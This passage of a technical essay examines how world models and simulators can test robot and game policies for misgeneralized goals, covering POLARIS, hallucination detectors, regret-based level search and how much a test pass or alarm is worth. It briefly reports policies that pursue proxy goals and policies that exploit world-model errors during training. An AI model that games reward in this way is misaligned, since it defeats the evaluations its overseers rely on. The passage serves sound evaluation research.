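A verdict of success or failure is also too crude here, since a policy that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident. The judge should see every frame and report whether the character changed course towards the coin, whether it passed within reach and kept going, and what it did afterwards. In *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues give their judge a written scoring guide intended to stop the world model's errors from affecting the verdict. With a similar guide, the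 judge could discard any rollout where the coin moves or disappears, instead of counting it as a failure.

A few dozen rollouts would often be enough to test for a single suspected goal, and a person can watch those in an hour. Machine judges make more sense for searching thousands of edited scenes for suspicious behaviour, with people checking the flagged scenes and a sample of the rest.

### When an editable simulator is available

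Anyone who can edit the real environment or an accurate simulator of it has little reason to use a learned world model for this test. CoinRun's own program also detects when the character touches the coin, which removes the scoring problem.

POLARIS, a system from Jain and colleagues, considerably weakens the usual objection that building a simulator of a real kitchen takes too long. A user films a scene for a few minutes, and software turns the video into a 3D model made of small coloured discs, which looks realistic from any angle. Another program creates 3D objects from photographs, and a conventional physics engine handles movement and contact. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total. The user can then place each object at chosen coordinates and write a rule for success, such as a certain object being inside a certain container.

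The comparison covered five policies in six real scenes and their reconstructions. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.83 and was at least 0.81 in every scene. The simulator's ranking of the policies also held up under random changes of up to 20% in friction and the objects' masses. The video model Ctrl-World clearly misranked the same policies, with a rank violation of 0.23. Ctrl-World is one model, released in 2025, so the comparison doesn't show that every video model would do worse. But a physics engine has a basic advantage in a test with a moved object, because it applies the same laws wherever the object is.

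POLARIS changes the policy it tests, which matters more for detecting wrong goals than for ranking policies. Policies trained on real pictures didn't at first behave reliably enough in the reconstructions, so Jain and colleagues trained each one a little further, with about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes making up a tenth of the training mix. The correlations depend on this step. But demonstrations with objects in varied positions might weaken a proxy goal before the test begins, as a few randomly placed coins did in CoinRun, and the tester would then clear a policy that differs from the one on the robot. Recording the extra demonstrations with objects in their usual places would reduce that risk.

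The absolute success rates also still differ from those on the real robot, and one of the five policies did much worse in the reconstructions. The experiments cover only rigid objects. A tester who suspects that a robot reaches for a mug's old position can scan the table and move the mug in POLARIS, but the scene with a person's hand next to the red block would be much harder to build there. For hands, cloth and liquids, a video world model may be the only practical way to run the test before using a real robot.

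## Recognising false renderings and interpreting the test

A tester who runs a policy in a rendered scene with hands or liquids rarely has a real recording of the same scene. The test then depends on the fifth premise, that someone can tell when the rendering is wrong. People can see a coin vanish, but a misplaced wall looks as real as any other. Several teams have therefore tried to compute a warning signal from the world model itself.

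### Signals from the model's own predictions

Hansen and Wang propose three signals that need no labels and no extra training. One is a round-trip residual. The dynamics model predicts a latent $\hat z$, the decoder turns it into a picture, and the encoder turns the picture back into a latent:

$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - \mathrm{Enc}(\mathrm{Dec}(\hat z)) \rVert .$$

A latent like those of real training frames should come back almost unchanged, while one that represents a garbled scene usually won't.

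Another signal measures instability during denoising. The model makes each new latent from random noise in $K$ passes (eight in their experiments), and every pass gives an estimate $\hat x^{(k)}$ of the finished latent. The signal is the average movement of this estimate over the second half of the passes:

$$u_f = \frac{2}{K} \sum_{k=K/2+1}^{K} \lVert \hat x^{(k)} - \hat x^{(k-1)} \rVert .$$

If the earlier frames and the action determine the next frame clearly, the estimate settles early. The remaining signal is disagreement between random seeds. The model predicts the same step $N$ times from different noise, and the signal is the spread of the results around their mean $\bar z$:

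$$u_s = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat z^{(i)} - \bar z \rVert^2 .$$

All three rise when a lot is moving on screen, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each by $m$, the typical change in the latent from one step to the next.

The test used 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. Each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error, measured relative to a video that just repeats the last frame. That is a strong result for signals that need so little computation, but every sequence came from one of the 200 training tasks. Some of the correlation may also come from differences between easy and hard tasks, which wouldn't help a tester pick out the bad rollouts within one task.

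Hansen and Wang also measured how well the signals identify two specific faults. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a faulty case gets a stronger warning signal than a sound one, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Signal | Model ignores actions | Rollout no better than a frozen picture |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability during denoising | 0.868 | 0.939 |
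| Disagreement between seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

The amount of motion identifies bad rollouts almost as well as the signals built for that purpose. Those signals offer a larger improvement over motion when the problem is that the model ignores actions.

There is some evidence that the residual rises when scenes are unfamiliar to the tokenizer. After the correction for motion, it averaged 3.86 on the ten new tasks and 1.33 on ten training tasks. But it doesn't always track rollout quality. When Hansen and Wang updated only the dynamics model, using recordings of random behaviour, the rollouts on the new tasks got slightly better and the residual rose.

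Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, trained a separate network to judge whether one latent could follow another. They took real transitions from $z_t$ to $z_{t+1}$, added noise to $z_{t+1}$, and trained the network $s_\theta$ to point back towards the clean latent. For a predicted latent, the size of this correction,

$$D = \lVert s_\theta(\hat z_{t+1} \mid z_t) \rVert^2,$$

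estimates how far the prediction lies from anything that could really come next. The network needs about 500 recordings and no examples of errors, and the world model stays as it is.

MEND's AUROC was 0.80 in a simple navigation task called Wall and 0.69 in a maze. A cruder detector, which fits a single bell curve to valid states, scored 0.65 in Wall and 0.63 in the maze. A tester relying on MEND in the maze would still wrongly trust many rollouts. MEND is better at locating errors, because it gives each image patch in its latent grid a separate score. In the maze it scored 0.87 at finding the wrong patches, on a measure where guessing would score 0.50. Locating errors is useful because an error in the patch containing the coin matters far more than one in the sky.

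MEND doesn't take the action as input. If the policy commands a jump and the model shows the character standing still, MEND should accept the prediction, since standing still is possible at that point. Versions that used the action were no better. A tester would still have to swap actions by hand and see whether the picture changes.

### Surprise

Dreamer's built-in measure of surprise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the latent distribution it predicts for a frame and the one it infers from that frame. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

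Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, turned this into an alarm for DreamerV2 that needs no hand-set threshold. Write $q(h,x)$ for the latent distribution given memory $h$ and frame $x$, $p(h)$ for the prediction from memory alone, and $h_0$ for a blank memory. The alarm sounds when

$$\mathrm{KL}[q(h,x)\,\Vert\,p(h)] > \mathrm{KL}[q(h,x)\,\Vert\,p(h_0)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(h,x)\,\Vert\,q(h_0,x)].$$

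The left side is the surprise, and the right side is how much the frame helps identify the latent when the model has no memory to use.

In unchanged environments, the false alarm rate was at most 1%. The alarm's underlying score detected invisible cars in an Atari road-crossing game almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The AUROC was 0.95 for changed gravity in a submarine game, but 0.51, no better than chance, for changed damping in a four-legged robot.

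One of their failures is especially relevant to wrong goals. An agent had learned to cross a small map from left to right, through a door, to a goal. The team then disabled the goal. The alarm was only 49% accurate, because it often went off when the agent saw the back of the door, which the agent had no reason to look at in training. Training the agent from both sides of the map raised the accuracy to 91%. The alarm responds to anything unfamiliar, so a coin halfway along a level could set it off even if the model encodes the coin perfectly.

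Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, compare DreamerV3's predictions with what happens over the next 16 steps:

$$e_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert \hat x_{t+i} - x_{t+i} \rvert, \qquad n = 16.$$

The model's error rose when researchers increased gravity by 50% for a simulated walker and when they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick. Some other changes were indistinguishable from noise in the average, although they often showed up in individual measurements. In a lunar landing game, the researchers pushed the spacecraft far to the right, where it had rarely been in training, and the model predicted that it would disappear.

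Both methods need the real next frame, which an imagined rollout doesn't have, so they can't certify the imagined part of the test. They can still check the real frames leading up to a rollout, or stop a robot later if the world departs from the model's predictions.

### A new maze redrawn as a familiar one

Suppose the tokenizer replaces an unseen maze with one from its training data, as Hansen and Wang describe. It encodes the real picture $x$ as the latent $z = \mathrm{Enc}(x)$, then decodes $z$ to $x' = \mathrm{Dec}(z)$, a clean picture of the familiar maze. Because the tokenizer handles familiar mazes well, encoding $x'$ gives $z$ again, so the round-trip residual is close to zero even though $x'$ has the wrong walls.

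The other latent signals would miss it too. The dynamics model is now working from a familiar maze, so its estimates settle quickly and different seeds give similar results. MEND checks whether the next latent could follow the current one, and both represent the same familiar maze. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that this approach assumes hallucinated states lie outside the set of valid ones. Their detector therefore can't catch a state that is valid but wrong.

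Real redrawings are probably often messier than this. The high residual on Hansen and Wang's new tasks suggests that many encodings fall between familiar scenes. But they report no separate figure for mazes, and an average can hide a few clean substitutions. These substitutions are the most dangerous because the rollout looks good and no internal signal indicates a problem.

Comparing the decoded opening frame with the original would still catch the error, because $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ is large if the walls have moved. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues use this kind of comparison to reject bad camera images in driving simulators. They blank out the model's memory first, so that earlier frames can't affect the reconstruction. They tested faults such as glare and blocked views, and the tests would be worth repeating with new layouts.

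The agent then ignores a rejected image and acts on the model's own prediction. This makes sense when the lens is dirty, but in a test it would replace the new maze with the model's prediction, so a tester should stop the rollout instead. The comparison also requires an original image, which doesn't exist for a Genie scene made from a text prompt or for the later frames of any imagined rollout.

### Fifty real recordings

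If the world model renders a new configuration badly, its builders can collect real data from that configuration and train the model further. Besides the 50 recordings of random behaviour per task, Hansen and Wang tried other ways of collecting data for their ten new tasks, each time updating both the tokenizer and the dynamics model. In the "curiosity" method, the model predicts the outcomes of many action sequences, and the system picks the one with the highest predicted residual and runs it in the real simulator.

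| Recordings added | Rollout quality relative to a frozen picture (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Fifty recordings were enough to turn useless video into good video. Planning improved much less, and with random actions or none it got worse, even though the video was far better. Better video clearly doesn't guarantee better planning, but small differences in the planning scores mean little because they come from three episodes per task.

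The objection to starting from real frames also applies here. Anyone who can make 50 recordings in the new configuration can run the policy there directly, so they don't need the world model for that one configuration.

The best reply is that a little real data may make many other configurations testable. A tester could record CoinRun with the coin in ten places and then use the model to render it in a thousand. The recordings also don't have to come from the policy under test. A person could steer a robot arm near a hot pan before anyone lets the policy try. A model trained on those recordings could also test next year's policy, whereas real test runs provide evidence only about the policy that made them.

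Whether the reply holds depends on how much the new data covers, and Hansen and Wang don't settle that, because they evaluated the adapted models on the same ten tasks. Other results are mixed. Kang and colleagues' video models handled missing speeds well when the training data included nearby speeds above and below them. But in the drone experiments, training on five fixed room arrangements instead of one did not improve the accuracy of imagined flights in random rooms. It would therefore be better to spread the recordings across many places than to make many in a few, and to keep some out of training as a check. The careful operator also leaves a gap in the data, because recordings in which nobody touches the hot pan don't show what happens when a policy does.

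### Searching for revealing configurations

So far, the tester has known which configuration to try. Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer a way to search when nobody knows. Their measure is regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and what the policy gets:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A mouse that runs to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere has high regret. Regret is a better guide than low reward because an unsolvable level also produces low reward but has no regret.

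They use regret to choose training levels. A program keeps a store of levels on which the policy has high regret, trains the policy on them, and updates the store as the policy improves. The more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward under any mix of levels from the same space, so it can't have learned a proxy goal that loses more reward than that.

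When the search had exact regrets, ACCEL largely prevented the failure in all three environments, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. It could succeed even with no distinguishing levels if its edits could create them. To test a finished policy, one would run the same search without the training step and inspect the levels it finds.

Exact regret requires knowing the best possible reward, which a program computed by solving each maze. Without that program, the regret estimate used the best reward the agent had ever earned on the level. This estimate failed in the game with keys and chests. Distinguishing levels there had few chests, and the agent rarely did well in them by luck, so their estimated regret was small. ACCEL did worse with this estimate than training with no search.

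Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention world models as a possible source of levels. But a search inside a learned model maximizes the regret the model shows, which is

$$\hat G(\theta) = G(\theta) + e(\theta),$$

where $e$ is the error that the rendering introduces. Picking the highest $\hat G$ favours configurations with high true regret and also configurations with large positive errors. Suppose a policy is sound in all of 1,000 configurations and the errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the most reward possible. The highest measured regret would still be about 0.32 on average. A thorough search makes this worse, because it has more errors to choose from.

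Researchers who train policies inside learned models call the same effect model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) notes that these models are uncertain where data is scarce, and that training inside one provides no real-world trial and error to correct the mistakes. *WoVR* (2026) notes that robot policies can exploit errors that build up over a rollout. Exploitation doesn't always happen. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual rewards differed little when the task was to swing up a two-link pendulum, probably because the system looked only a short way ahead and replanned from the real state at every step. A tester can use the same short horizon but can't replan from real states.

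Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) came closest to a regret search inside a world model in *Imagined Autocurricula*. They trained a world model on recordings from 200 levels each of CoinRun and six other games, then trained agents entirely inside it, with a program choosing which imagined episodes to repeat. On new real levels of CoinRun, their agents scored 6.20, compared with 5.36 when the program chose at random. The search evidently found useful practice despite the model's errors.

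The search wouldn't find a moved coin, though, because every imagined episode began from a recorded frame, and the search varied only the frame and the length of the episode. Its scoring rule is also wrong for this purpose. It counts outcomes that are better than the agent's value estimate and ignores those that are worse. An agent that runs past the coin and gets no reward at the wall does much worse than its value estimate, but this rule would score that as zero.

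A tester can also search directly for the world model's errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) sets up a game in which an adversary looks for the policy whose value differs most between the simulator and reality, and the simulator learns to reduce that difference. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, keep the policy fixed and look for valid starting conditions where the model predicts badly. They tested this on the block-pushing task Push-T, with 12,016 candidates and a limit of 64 trials. Their search found a severe error in 54.7% of runs, compared with 40.6% for a standard search method and 10.9% for random choice.

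Any such search favours cases where the error was large by chance, so Shi and colleagues repeat the selected cases with fresh random seeds and also test neighbouring cases. The errors persisted. A regret search should include the same check, but this check removes only errors that vary with the seed. A model that always puts the coin back by the wall will do so on every repeat. Shi and colleagues can catch systematic errors because they compare the predictions with the real simulator, but someone testing a hot-pan scene can't make that comparison.

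### What an alarm and a pass are worth

An example with invented numbers shows how rendering errors affect the result. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 configurations, of which 100 would really make the policy fail and 900 are harmless. The world model renders 80% of each group faithfully. When it renders a failure falsely, the policy appears to succeed. It also renders 180 harmless configurations falsely, and the policy appears to fail in 60 of them.

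The test then raises 140 alarms, of which 80 are true, and misses 20 failures. Suppose instead that the model renders only 20% of the failing configurations faithfully, but renders the harmless ones as well as before.

| | 80% of failures rendered faithfully | 20% of failures rendered faithfully |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 80 | 20 |
| False alarms | 60 | 60 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 57% | 25% |
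| Failures missed | 20 | 80 |
| Configurations passed | 860 | 920 |
| Chance of a real failure after a pass | 2.3% | 8.7% |

Before any test, a configuration has a 10% chance of revealing a failure. A pass lowers that to 2.3% in the better case but only to 8.7% in the worse case, where the tester learns almost nothing. The share of all configurations that the model renders faithfully falls only from 80% to 74% between the two cases, so even a carefully measured average accuracy would hardly distinguish them.

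For goal misgeneralization, the worse case is more realistic if the world model learned from the same data as the policy, because both then lack the configurations that would reveal the misgeneralized goal. Zhang and colleagues found that world models usually understate a drop in success. This gives some support to the assumption that false renderings hide failures, but it doesn't give a rate of false alarms.

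Alarms remain useful even in the worse case, because people can check them. Physically staging all 80 flagged configurations would uncover 20 failures, compared with about eight for 80 configurations chosen at random. The Veo team confirmed two hazards this way, using real props. Once the real robot reaches for the wrong object, the quality of the rendering no longer matters, but someone still has to work out whether the robot had the wrong goal or moved clumsily.

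A pass gives the tester nothing comparable to check. The tester could stage the 920 passed configurations too, but the point of using a world model was to avoid that work. If a detector rejects a rollout, that configuration is still untested and doesn't count as a pass.

A pass is informative if there is evidence that the model shows failures when they exist. The most direct way to get that evidence is to run a policy with a known fault. Before trusting a pass in CoinRun, a tester should run one of Langosco and colleagues' coin-ignoring agents in the same rendered levels. If that agent also passes, the test can't detect the fault. If the model reproduces 30 out of 30 known failures, its true miss rate is probably below about 10%, and a pass in the example above would then leave around a 1% chance of failure.

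That estimate assumes that the known failures resemble the unknown ones. Known failures come from configurations somebody has already thought of and staged, and a model's builders may well have added recordings of them to its training data.
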